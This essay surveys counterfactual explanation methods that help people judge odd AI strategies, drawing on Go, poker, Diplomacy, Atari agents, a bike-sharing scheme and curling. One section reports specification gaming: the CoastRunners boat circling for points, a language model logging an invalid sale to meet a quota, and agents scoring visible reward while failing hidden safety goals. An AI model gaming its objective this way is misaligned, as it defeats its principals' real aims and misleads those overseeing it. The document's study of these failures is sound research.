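# Counterfactual explanations for judging unintuitive AI strategies

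## What has to be judged when an AI's strategy looks odd

A counterfactual explanation of an AI system's choice describes a change to the situation or to the choice, and what would then have happened. Researchers propose such explanations chiefly for people who have to rely on a system but can't follow how it works, and the need is greatest when the system does something that looks wrong. Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major titles in shogi (Japanese chess), observed that some moves by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, contradict shogi theory. It will bring its king to the centre of the board, which looks dangerous to a human, and yet "incredibly it remains in control of the board". Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the remark in *AlphaZero* (2018), and Silva, Bowling and Lelis quoted it at the start of *Teaching People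 by Justifying Tree Search Decisions* (2021), their attempt to teach people a program's strategies.

Habu had the skill to see that the program was still in control. A beginner would see a king in danger and would not know whether the program had found something new or had blundered.

### Why a strategy can look odd

Sometimes the strategy is better than the person watching can see. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played five games of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game it played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board, which players learn to make only on the third or fourth. DeepMind's David Silver recalls, in an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), that spectators suspected the human operator had misplaced the stone. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now study the move.

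The same collection includes cases from other games. Libratus, a program that beat leading poker professionals in 2017, would sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars when the pot held 100 or 200. Strong players had mostly ignored such bets because they associated them with bad play. Diplodocus, an agent for a version of the board game Diplomacy without communication between players, built up Germany as a naval power, although fleets do little to defend it. Playing England, it once abandoned its entire homeland, later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position.

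Part of the oddness comes from different attitudes to risk. Dharna and colleagues point out that these training methods favour the highest average reward, while people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player, suspected that Diplodocus's German opening would improve his average result, but he still would not play it in full because it might ruin a game he would otherwise do well in. It isn't obvious that he was wrong, since whether the opening is better for him depends on whether he wants the best average or a dependable result.

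An odd move can also be a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, acknowledged in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) that AlphaGo's reply to Lee's brilliant move 78 in the fourth game was an error. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports his account of how AlphaGo's value network, the component that estimates the chance of winning, still gave about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87. Anyone relying on that estimate would have been wrongly reassured for several moves. According to Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer*, commentators had wondered throughout the match whether AlphaGo's unusual moves were errors, and usually they were not. A spectator who had learned from the first three games to trust such moves would have trusted this one too. Even after a game, and even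 when AlphaGo has won, it can be unclear whether an odd move was a mistake. In the fifth game, which AlphaGo won, one commentator thought that move 48 resembled the earlier error, while Hassabis allowed that an early move that looked like a mistake might have been a creative new idea.

A strategy may also look odd because it serves a goal that the user does not share. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded the agent with the game's own score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the route. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. This strategy scored on average 20 percent more than human players, so it was not a miscalculation, even though the boat caught fire,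 hit other boats, and went the wrong way round the track.

Language models behave in similar ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how often models exploit flaws in their tasks across eight settings. In one, a model meets its sales quota by logging an invalid sale. Strategies that look normal can also be flawed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests in small text-based grid worlds, where leading models often earned a high visible reward while failing a hidden safety objective. In one world, the models did well on the hidden objective, but only because they had misunderstood the environment.

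So the person has to judge whether the system correctly predicts the results of its choices and whether the person wants those results. Move 37 passes both tests. At move 79, AlphaGo was trying to win, as its makers wanted, but it had misjudged its position. The boat had learned accurately where the points were, but its makers wanted something other than collecting points.

### Reward, expected value and justification

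An agent is a system that chooses actions one after another to reach a goal. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, by which it picks an action in each situation, or state. In reinforcement learning the agent acquires its policy by trial and error: it acts, the state changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard formal picture, in which one function assigns a reward to each action in each state and another gives the probabilities of the states that may follow. The agent's aim is to make the total, called the return, as large as it can:

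$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here *r* is the reward at each later step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much distant rewards count. Returns depend partly on chance, so an agent can only compare their averages. The expected value of an action *a* in a state *s*, written *Q(s, a)*, is the average return if the agent takes *a* and then follows its policy.

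Many agents have to learn these values. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent starts with rough estimates and corrects them after every step. It adds the reward just received to the (discounted) value of the best next action, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. The learned value can be wrong, as at AlphaGo's move 79. Even an accurate value may be based on a reward that nobody would have chosen on reflection, as with the boat.

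Here, a strategy is justified if its expected result, judged by the user's own goal, is at least as good as that of the available alternatives. The agent's reward is not enough to show that a strategy is justified. Nor is the actual outcome, since a justified strategy may fail through bad luck and a foolish one may succeed. The user can err by rejecting a justified strategy or by accepting one they should have questioned or rejected. The second error is usually called overreliance.

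### One move, a whole policy, and who is judging

AlphaGo played move 37, a strong move, on 10 March 2016 and move 79, a mistake, on 13 March. Judging one action therefore tells us little about the next, and it is different from judging the policy. AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the reigning computer shogi champion, which is strong evidence about its play as a whole but does not show that it was right to move its king into the open in any particular game.

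Research on explanation reflects this difference. Silva and colleagues separate "local" explanations of single actions from "global" explanations of an agent's general behaviour. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by what they try to explain, and includes sequences of interactions as a level between single actions and the policy. Users often care about the sequence. As Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) remark in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, a passenger in a self-driving car is unlikely to ask why it changed the steering angle slightly, but may well ask why it took one road rather than another.

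The word "non-expert" is also ambiguous, since it can describe someone who lacks skill in the task, knowledge of AI, or both. Lee Sedol understood Go better than almost anyone but had no need to know how a value network works. The researchers watching the second game in DeepMind's London office were in nearly the opposite position, because they had helped to build AlphaGo but knew less about Go than he did. Marc Lanctot, one of them, recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that everyone in the room could tell something unexpected had happened, but many could not explain it, and they spent the next hour or two guessing at the program's plan.

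A person who lacks skill in the task may not know which alternatives were available or what a good result looks like, while someone who knows little about AI may mistake an estimate of 70% for a fact about the game, or assume that a high score means the AI finished the race. Studies can measure the two kinds of ignorance separately. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Participants rated their theoretical knowledge of AI and their practical experience with it, each from zero to ten, and said whether they had bought a house, or seriously considered it, in the past five years. If a trial describes its participants only as "lay users", readers can't tell whether its explanations made up for a lack of task skill or a lack of knowledge about AI.

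### The smallest change that alters the output

The standard definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from work on automated decisions about people, not from games. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote for people affected by such decisions, such as an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan. In their example, the explanation is that the bank refused the loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have offered it if the income had been £45,000. The general form is that the system returned one output because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. Such an explanation shows how the decision depends on facts outside the system, without describing the system's internal workings, which may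 involve millions of numbers.

There are usually many changes that would flip a decision, and Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest, which they call the closest possible world. They find it by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

In this formula, *xᵢ* is the original input, *x′* is the altered input, *y′* is the output the person wants, and *f* is the model, with its trained weights *w* held fixed. The first term penalises the difference between the model's output for *x′* and *y′*. The second, a distance *d*, penalises large alterations. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The procedure finds the best *x′*, raises λ to penalise the difference in output more heavily, and searches again until the output is close enough to *y′*.

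The counterfactual a search finds depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation), then adding up the results. This makes changes in different units comparable and tends to produce explanations that alter only a few features. Their example is a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score in the LSAT, the entrance exam. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an LSAT score of 39 and a predicted result slightly above the mean, and the search looked for changes that would bring the prediction down to the mean. With an ordinary squared distance, and race held at its original value, it cut the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the LSAT score, to 38.4. With the weighted distance,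 it left the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the LSAT score to 34. Both counterfactuals reach the same prediction, but they point the student to different causes. The paper therefore recommends offering several counterfactuals where a single one would be misleadingly selective. It also warns that a feature's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that the feature played no part in the prediction.

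A generated counterfactual fails in a more basic way if the system would not respond to the altered input as the explanation claims. Validity is the share of generated counterfactuals for which the system does respond as claimed. Fidelity is a broader concept, covering how accurately an explanation describes the system.

Neither of these makes the decision a good one. Wachter and colleagues base their definition on what a person's belief depends on, and they note that the belief need not reflect reality. Someone may trust another person for being a Capricorn. Without the star sign there would be no trust, but that doesn't make the trust any more sensible. This hardly matters to a refused applicant who wants to know what to change, but it matters a good deal to someone trying to find out whether a strange strategy is sound.

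### Why sequences of choices are harder

Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the definition cannot simply carry over from loan decisions, which take one input and give one output, to an agent's choices, which follow from earlier steps and affect later ones. Rewards may arrive long after the action that earned them, so the reason for an action can lie many steps away. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid moves right because it picked up a blue key some time ago and the blue lock lies in that direction, a reason that someone looking only at its present position will miss. In another, a self-driving taxi takes a longer route than its passenger expects because it is on its way to collect a second passenger. The useful counterfactual here changes the goal, since changing the details of the street would explain little. If the taxi had only the current passenger to deliver, it would have taken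 the shorter route.

There is also no labelled data. Supervised learning, the usual method behind a credit model, starts from examples with the right answers attached, which also show what realistic inputs look like. A reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own experience, so there is no list of correct moves to check the odd one against, and it is less clear which altered situations are realistic. Long plans also make it harder to judge how close two states are, because states that look almost the same can be many moves apart, or the rules of the game may offer no way from one to the other. It is little help to tell a user that the agent would have acted differently in a state that could never have occurred.

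Progress on these problems has been slow. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods remain under-represented in the field. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) found in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* that earlier work had kept to simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. They ran their own tests on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations.

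That paper also shows how the phrase "counterfactual explanation" has come to cover two different things. In its introductory example, a walking robot turns left and justifies the turn by showing that it would have fallen into a hole had it gone straight on. This is a counterfactual outcome, where the situation stays the same and the action changes. The methods the paper tests produce counterfactual states, which are slightly altered situations in which the agent would have acted differently. Wachter's loan applicant receives the equivalent of a counterfactual state. A person who doubts the robot's left turn might want to know what would have happened if it had gone straight on, or what change in the situation would have made it act differently.

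### A delivery robot that takes the long way round

An invented example illustrates the differences. A robot has to carry a parcel across a building. It gets 20 points for arriving, loses 1 point for every step, and loses 30 points if it slips, which doesn't stop it from arriving. It can take a corridor of 8 steps with a 0.3 chance of slipping, or a detour of 14 steps with no risk. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The robot takes the detour, which looks odd to someone who sees a short, open corridor.

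| Route | Arrival | Steps | Expected loss from slipping | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 20 | −8 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | 3 |
| Detour | 20 | −14 | 0 | 6 |

The detour is worth 6 points and the corridor 3, so the detour is justified if the points reflect what the user cares about and the figure of 0.3 is right. If the user cared only about speed and not about slips, the corridor would be worth 12 and the robot's choice would be wrong. Another robot might take the same detour because it misjudged the risk or had a different goal, and its behavior would look the same to an observer.

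On seven trips out of ten, the robot wouldn't slip in the corridor and would earn 12 points, twice as many as on the detour. On the other three, it would get −18. Somebody who tried the corridor only once or twice would probably conclude that the robot was wasting time on the detour, because so few trips don't reveal the average. This cautious robot can look wasteful, just as the Diplomacy agent looked reckless to cautious people, but in both cases the average result determines which strategy is better.

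The detour the system took is called the fact, and the corridor the user had in mind as the alternative is called the foil. A contrastive explanation answers "why this instead of that?" and keeps to the differences between the two. The foil is easy to guess when there are only two routes, but with more, the system may not know which one the user expected, because people often leave it unsaid, as *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) points out.

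Researchers disagree about what a user puzzled by such a robot most needs. Some would show a counterfactual state, meaning how the corridor would have had to differ for the robot to take it. Others would show a counterfactual outcome, meaning where the expected move would have led. Silva and colleagues' curling system does this by comparing a program's chosen shot with slightly different ones that lower the chance of winning. A third group would fit the explanation to what the user expected and why. There is also a case for withholding the recommendation, giving the arguments for and against each route, and letting the user decide. Sceptics of all four approaches object that a completely accurate explanation can still lead the user to the wrong verdict.

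## The view that users need to see what would have changed the decision

Pacman is a maze game in which the player eats pills and avoids ghosts. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) shows an agent that passes up the shortest path to a pill in the top right corner. The agent may be avoiding a ghost, or it may have failed to learn that this path is the shortest. The paper then shows the same maze without the ghost, and the agent takes the shortest path. So the agent can find the path, and it passed it up because of the ghost.

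The main attraction of counterfactual states is that they show users what would have changed the agent's decision. A user who sees only the detour can't tell whether the agent is cautious or incompetent, but the two kinds of agent would behave differently with the ghost gone. Users can make this comparison without knowing how a neural network works. People explain detours to each other in the same way. Huber and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that would have moved straight to its target if a worker had not been in the way.

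Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, add an argument for showing states rather than outcomes. Someone who asks why the robot did not go straight on can often guess where that route leads, but not what about the situation made the robot do something else. They also can't retrain the robot, but they may be able to change its surroundings. In one hypothetical case, a user who learns that the colour of a pallet affects the robot's behaviour can change the pallet. Singh and colleagues did not test whether people could correct a robot's behaviour in this way, so that part of the argument is still a conjecture.

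The parts of a counterfactual that stay the same can also be informative. In Space Invaders, the player steers a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at descending aliens. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained one agent that could not see its own ship. It scored about as well as a normal agent, and the flaw was hard to spot by watching it play. But the ship never moved in this agent's counterfactual states, as one would expect if the ship's position had no effect on the agent's choices. Olson and colleagues want people to use such explanations before deploying a system, by replaying its behaviour and asking for a counterfactual at key moments.

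Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, used counterfactuals to interpret a simulated driver that was accelerating on a motorway. Their method made the agent slow down by surrounding it with cars in every lane, and made it move left by closing the lanes ahead and to the right. They infer that the policy is rational, because the changes needed to alter its decision are reasonable. That seems fair within limits, but an agent that drives much too fast might pass the same check, because the pictures show which things the agent reacts to but little about how strongly it reacts.

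### The delivery robot's threshold

With the delivery robot it is possible to say how strongly. If *p* is the chance of slipping, the corridor is worth 12 − 30*p* points, while the detour is worth 6. The two are equal when

$$12 - 30p = 6, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.2$$

The robot estimates a 0.3 chance of slipping in the corridor, so it takes the detour. It would take the corridor if the chance were below 0.2, so the counterfactual state is the same building with a less slippery floor.

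A user can use this threshold to check both the robot's estimate and its goals. If they know that people slip in the corridor only one time in twenty, the robot's estimate must be wrong and it should have gone that way. If they accept the estimate, they can still ask whether 0.2 is a sensible threshold. At that chance, the expected loss from slipping is 6 points, the same as the loss from walking six extra steps, so the threshold suits somebody who would walk 30 extra steps to avoid a certain slip. A robot that lost 60 points for each slip would switch at 0.1, and a user who thought that overcautious would be disagreeing with its goals.

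All this depends on the explanation including a number. A picture of the corridor with a dry floor would show the user that the floor affects the robot's decision, but the user could not tell from it whether the robot gives the floor too much weight.

The robot would also take the corridor if the detour were longer than 17 steps, or if the penalty for a slip were less than 20 points. Changing the penalty alters the robot's reward but not the building. In their 2022 review, Gajcin and Dusparic argue that explanations of agents should cover such causes. Besides the features of the state, they list the agent's current goal, its preference among objectives, unexpected events and social expectations. Suppose a self-driving car fails to slow down and hits the car in front. Perhaps it would have slowed if it had preferred safety to speed, which would suggest correcting its objective. The methods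 described below change only the state, so the user has to infer what the agent is aiming at.

### Searching inside the agent's network

The robot's choice depends on one number, so its counterfactual is easy to find. An agent that plays Atari games receives thousands of pixels, and altering them directly tends to produce pictures the game would never show. When Olson and colleagues tried an existing technique of this kind, it either left the picture unchanged or filled it with "snow". Their own method first learns what pictures from the game look like.

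They first divide the agent's neural network in two. The first part, *A*, turns a picture *s* into a list of 256 numbers, *z*. The second part, π, turns *z* into a probability for each action. Separately, they train an encoder, *E*, that compresses the picture to 16 numbers, and a generator, *G*, that redraws the picture from those 16 numbers and the action probabilities.

The generator would normally ignore the action probabilities, because *E(s)* already holds enough information to redraw the picture. To prevent this, the researchers train another network, the discriminator, to predict the probabilities from *E(s)*, and they train the encoder to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. The resulting "action-invariant" encoding keeps the rest of the scene but loses whatever determines the action. The generator then has to get that information from the probabilities, so changing them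 changes the picture. A training weight controls how strictly the encoder must remove information about the action. If the weight is too high, the pictures become unrealistic, and if it is too low, they hardly change.

It would be simplest to give the desired action, *a′*, a probability of 1, but the agent rarely produces such a distribution and the pictures suffer. Olson and colleagues therefore train another pair of networks, a Wasserstein auto-encoder. Its encoder, *E_W*, compresses *z* into a space where neighbouring points correspond to plausible internal states of the agent, and its decoder, *D_W*, converts such points back. The search starts from the point for the current picture and looks for

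$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w} \; \lVert z_w - E_W(A(s))\rVert_2^2 + \log\bigl(1-\pi(D_W(z_w),a')\bigr)$$

The first term penalises distance from the current situation, and the second falls as the desired action becomes more likely. The formula is close to the one Wachter and colleagues use for loan decisions, except that it measures distance in the agent's internal representation. The generator then produces the counterfactual state from *E(s)* and the new probabilities, and a coloured overlay marks what has changed.

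Some of the results are easy to read. In Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its cubes, and one counterfactual shows that the agent would have moved up and to the left if it had already visited the square to the upper right. Other results are not easy to read, such as one from Seaquest, a submarine game, in which the generator drew two submarines although its training data never showed more than one. Olson and colleagues say they do not try to explain the long-term effects of following a policy.

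### Translating between actions

Olson's method needs access to the agent's internal numbers, and its generator isn't directly trained to make pictures that lead the agent to choose the new action. Huber and colleagues, whose team included Olson, tried to fix both problems with a technique that can turn horses into zebras in photographs without changing the background.

They treat each action as a kind of picture. All the states in which the agent goes up form one domain, all those in which it goes right form another, and so on:

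$$\mathcal{A}_i = \{\, s \in S \mid \pi(s) = a_i \,\}$$

To explain why the agent went up instead of right, the generator *G* translates the current picture from the "up" domain into the "right" domain. A discriminator with two outputs guides the generator's training. *D_src* scores how real a picture looks, and *D_cls* estimates which action the agent takes in it. Training tries to reduce three penalties, called losses.

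The adversarial loss makes the pictures realistic:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_{s}[D_{src}(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[D_{src}(G(s,a'))] - \lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\bigl[(\lVert\nabla_{\hat s} D_{src}(\hat s)\rVert_2-1)^2\bigr]$$

Here 𝔼 stands for an average. The first two terms give the gap between the scores of real and generated pictures. The discriminator is trained to widen this gap and the generator to close it. The last term stabilises training by keeping the discriminator's score from changing too sharply between similar pictures.

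The classification loss concerns the action and has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}^{a}_{cls} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}[-\log D_{cls}(a \mid s)], \qquad \mathcal{L}^{a'}_{cls} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))]$$

The first part trains the discriminator to recognise the agent's action in real pictures. The second part penalises the generator if the discriminator does not recognise the desired action in the generated picture.

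The reconstruction loss discourages unnecessary changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,a'}\bigl[\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1\bigr]$$

The generator translates the picture to the new action and back, and the reconstruction loss measures how far the result is from the original. The discriminator minimises −*L_adv* plus a weighted version of the first classification loss. The generator minimises *L_adv* plus weighted versions of the second classification loss and the reconstruction loss.

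The training pictures come from recordings of the agent at play. Huber and colleagues make a fifth of the moves random to create more varied situations, then discard the pictures in which the move was random. They also remove duplicates and reduce the number of pictures showing the most common actions. Since *D_cls* learns from these recordings, the method doesn't need access to the agent's internals. But *D_cls* only imitates the agent, so a generator trained to satisfy it often produces pictures for which the real agent doesn't take the intended action.

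Motion is a further difficulty, because Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together, which lets them see which way things are moving. Huber and colleagues generate only the latest frame and copy it four times when they test it on the agent, so that nothing in the scene moves. Samadi and colleagues generate all four frames. They also use a saliency map, which marks the pixels with the most influence on the agent, and penalise changes elsewhere. They train the generator against the agent itself instead of the imitation, which again requires access to the agent's network.

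Singh and colleagues generate the picture differently. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action. They train a second model on the same experience in reverse order, so that it predicts the earlier state from the later state and the action that led to it. Given the action the user wanted and the state it would have led to, this reverse model produces a picture of the state that should have come before. Their test agent made coffee in a simulated kitchen and had trained with every object in its usual place. When the researchers moved or removed an object, the picture could show what the agent had been expecting. They had deliberately made the agents this inflexible, which suits the method because a single displaced object was then the whole reason for the failure. The training also doesn't check whether the agent would take the desired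 action in the state pictured.

### Situations that the agent can reach

A realistic picture can still show a situation that could never follow from the present one. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) avoids this by searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one in which the agent takes the desired action. It scores each sequence on three measures, and lower scores are better on all three.

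*Reachability* is the number of actions in the sequence:

$$R(x,A) = \mathrm{len}(A)$$

What they call *fidelity* is narrower than the usual meaning of the word. It concerns how likely the agent would be to follow the sequence itself. Writing *xᵢ* for the state in which the agent takes action *aᵢ*, the measure is

$$F(x,A) = 1 - \prod_{a_i \in A} \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(Q(x_i,\cdot)\bigr)[a_i]$$

Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an agent that must pick up a red or a blue key and then open a door. One explanation might be that the agent would have gone to the door if it had collected the red key. If the agent prefers the blue key, this explanation is misleading about how it behaves.

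*Stochastic certainty* allows for chance events on the way:

$$S(x,A,a') = 1 - P\bigl[M(x') = a' \mid x' = A(x)\bigr]$$

The method estimates this probability by playing the sequence through several times (ten, in their tests). The total loss adds up the three measures, with weights α, β and γ that set how much each one counts:

$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

Suppose the weights are equal and sequences can have up to 20 actions, so reachability is divided by 20 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. One candidate takes four steps, each of which the agent would choose with probability 0.9, and the agent then takes the desired action in nine runs out of ten. Its loss is 0.2 + 0.34 + 0.1 = 0.64. Another takes two steps, and the agent then always takes the desired action, but it would choose the second step with probability 0.1. The loss is 0.1 + 0.91 + 0 = 1.01, so the longer candidate is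 preferred.

The search builds a tree of possible futures. In each of 300 rounds it picks a state, tries every action from there and scores the results, favouring promising branches but sometimes returning to neglected ones. At the end it keeps only the states in which the agent takes the desired action and returns the best one.

In a small grid game where the agent has to shoot a dragon, the search found no counterfactual for 123 of 500 queries. In 80 of those cases, the query concerned an action that a well-trained agent would never take in that game, such as moving left when the dragon is at the right-hand edge. A user who had expected that move would get no explanation, although it would have been useful to hear that the agent never makes it.

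RACCER also answers a slightly different question, because it looks for something that could still happen from the present state. Psychologists call this a prefactual, as in "if you increase your income, you will get the loan" rather than "if your income had been higher, you would have got it". Prefactuals are good for advice, but a person puzzled by a move the agent has already made is probably asking about the past.

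### Watching the agent from unfamiliar places

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, don't look for a state that flips a particular decision. They want users to be able to predict how an agent will behave in conditions it did not meet in training, and they do this by showing it in a wider range of situations. Their procedure has four steps:

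1. Run the agent in its training environment and pause it at a random moment.
2. Let a separate exploratory policy take over for a fixed number of steps and move the agent to a place it would not normally visit.
3. Hand control back to the agent's own policy.
4. Show the user a video of what it does from there.

They call the states reached this way counterfactual, although the agent does not have to act differently in them. The agent can reach these states because the exploratory policy uses only legal moves.

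In the test environment of four connected rooms on a grid, an agent that always starts in the top left room may take nearly the same path to the goal every time. A user could watch a hundred videos of that path without learning what the agent does in the top right room. Starting the agent there can show that it gets lost. This helps users judge the policy as a whole, particularly whether its smooth performance depends on a familiar starting point. It helps less with a single odd move, because the user has to work out from the videos what the agent is responding to.

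Frost and colleagues wrote the exploratory policy by hand, which was possible because the map was small enough for the policy to reach every square. A larger environment would need a learned policy. They also expect the method to fail if the rules of movement change everywhere, or if the agent later starts from somewhere it could not have reached in training.

### From games to a bike-sharing scheme

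The settings have become somewhat more realistic since Olson's Atari games. Samadi and colleagues used simulated motorways and roundabouts, and found that Olson's method could not be trained on the large roundabout pictures. In 2026 Gajcin and colleagues studied self-adaptive systems, which are software that adjusts its behaviour as conditions change, and put four methods into one library. Their agent moves bikes between stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme. Its input is 38 features, such as the number of bikes at each station and the type of day, and it chooses where to take bikes from, where to send them and how many to move, up to ten. It loses 100 points for each missing bike and 0.01 for each bike it moves.

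Two of the four methods are the original RACCER and a version of GANterfactual-RL adapted to work with lists of numbers instead of pictures. The other two, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind, replace RACCER's tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of 100 candidate action sequences over 24 generations. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the present state, while RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and searches for different past actions that would have led to a different decision, which is closer to what a puzzled user wants to know.

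All four methods produced a counterfactual for 99% of the 100 states tested, but they took very different amounts of time. GANterfactual-RL needed around 16 hours of training and then less than a millisecond for each explanation. The others needed no training, but each explanation took an average of 191 seconds with the original RACCER, 71 with RACCER-Rewind and 35 with RACCER-Advance. Half a minute may be acceptable to an operator reviewing yesterday's decisions, but it is too slow for a passenger wondering about a turn. GANterfactual-RL's explanations were faster but less realistic. Only 82% of its states obeyed basic rules, such as that a station cannot hold more bikes than it has room for, while the other three methods' states always did.

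The explanations have also become harder to read. The Pacman example works because only the ghost disappears. In the bike scheme, even the original RACCER, which made the fewest changes, altered about 12 of the 38 features (31%), and GANterfactual-RL altered about 26. A non-expert would probably struggle to tell which of those changes mattered. Gajcin and colleagues also accepted any change of action as a counterfactual, so a state where the agent moves seven bikes instead of eight would count, even if the user had asked why it didn't send the bikes to another station. Neither they nor Samadi and colleagues tried the explanations on users.

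## The view that users need to see where the expected move would have led

Justifying a choice means comparing it with the alternatives. The delivery robot's detour is justified only if it is worth more than the corridor with the floor as slippery as it is. Telling a user that the robot would have taken the corridor if the floor had been less slippery doesn't show this. On this view, a user who doubts the detour should see both values, 6 points for the detour and 3 for the corridor, preferably with the steps and slips behind them.

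People already ask for explanations in this form. Miller surveyed more than 250 papers on how people explain things to each other and concluded that people ask "why P rather than Q?", not simply "why P?". They tend to ask when something surprises them, and Q is what they expected.

Users may often be able to guess where the expected route leads when a robot is crossing a room. They are much less likely to guess correctly when a strategy seems strange, since it often seems that way because they have misjudged where the normal one leads. A shogi beginner who would have kept the king in the corner has no idea where that would have led thirty moves later.

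A comparison isn't always easier to follow, though. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) described an agent's policy to people either completely or only where it differed from a simple rule they had memorised. The complete description generally worked better when it was the same length or shorter, and no worse when it was longer. Both descriptions covered what the agent does, not where its alternatives lead, so the result is mainly a warning about presentation.

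A more serious difficulty is that the 6 and the 3 are the robot's points, and the user may not share its goals. For the CoastRunners boat, a comparison in points would have favoured circling in the lagoon over finishing the race. The user needs to see the outcomes in terms they can judge for themselves, and the methods below differ mainly in how they provide this.

### Curling shots that go slightly wrong

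In curling, two sides take turns sliding rocks down a sheet of ice towards a target called the house. After eight rocks each, a side scores a point for every rock that lies closer to the centre than any of its opponent's. A rock left in front of the house, called a guard, makes the rocks behind it harder to remove. Even Olympic players miss by a little, so a good shot must still work when it goes slightly wrong.

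Silva and colleagues explain shots chosen by KR-UCT, a program that plans by tree search, choosing shots for both sides. It plays each new line to the end of the game with a routine written for curling, then uses the result to update the estimates for the shots that led there. There are infinitely many possible shots, so the program estimates the value of a shot *a* from all the similar shots it has tried:

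$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i K(a,a_i)\, r_i}{\sum_i K(a,a_i)}$$

Here *rᵢ* is the result of shot *aᵢ*, and *K(a, aᵢ)* is the probability that a player who attempts *a* will deliver *aᵢ*. A shot that wins only when delivered perfectly gets a low value, because its near misses count too. The program finally picks the shot with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, which is larger when it has tried few similar shots.

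The justification system then works as follows:

1. It samples 10,000 shots that a player might deliver when attempting the chosen one. The size of the errors matches statistics from the men's events at the 2010 and 2014 Olympics.
2. It describes each result by yes-or-no features, such as whether the rock touches a certain line or lies behind a guard. The researchers took these features from curling manuals.
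3. It estimates the chance of winning for a player who attempts each of these shots, and finds the feature that best separates good shots from bad ones.
4. Among the shots that differ from the chosen one in this feature, it shows the one that matches it in the most other features.
5. It discards every shot that differs in this feature and repeats the process with the next one, until the remaining shots have all their features in common.

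In step 3, the system divides the shots into those with the feature (*f* = 1) and those without it (*f* = 0), and picks the feature for which the chances of winning vary least within the two groups:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \; \mathrm{Var}(S_{f=0}) + \mathrm{Var}(S_{f=1})$$

Suppose there are six shots, with winning chances of 64, 63, 62, 52, 51 and 50%. A feature that separates the first three from the last three leaves a total variance of about 1.3. One that puts 64, 63 and 50 in one group and 62, 52 and 51 in the other leaves about 65, so the system would choose the first feature. Under step 5, each later picture matches the chosen shot on all the features already shown, so the viewer can think about one difference at a time.

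The researchers' example comes from early in a game, when each side has placed one guard and it is red's turn. The search picks a shot that stops at the centre of the house, in line with red's own guard. The pictures concern that guard and the tee line, which crosses the sheet through the centre of the house.

| Shot | Change in red's chance of winning | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen shot | – | 63% |
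| Rock crosses the tee line | −5 points | 58% |
| Rock does not touch the tee line | −12 points | 51% |
| Rock is not in line with red's guard | −5 points | 58% |

Silva and colleagues explain in their paper that a rock in line with the guard is hard for yellow to remove, while a rock that crosses the tee line leaves space for yellow to get closer to the centre. The system shows only the pictures and the changes in the chance of winning, so the learner has to work out these reasons. Beginners apparently can, since those who studied this one justification did better on a later strategy test than those who had seen only the chosen shot.

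One of the alternative shots would come to rest in a position no worse than the chosen shot's, but it has a lower chance of winning because it is more likely to hit another rock on the way. The system is therefore comparing the decisions to attempt each shot, including the chance that the shot goes wrong, which is the right comparison for deciding whether a choice is justified.

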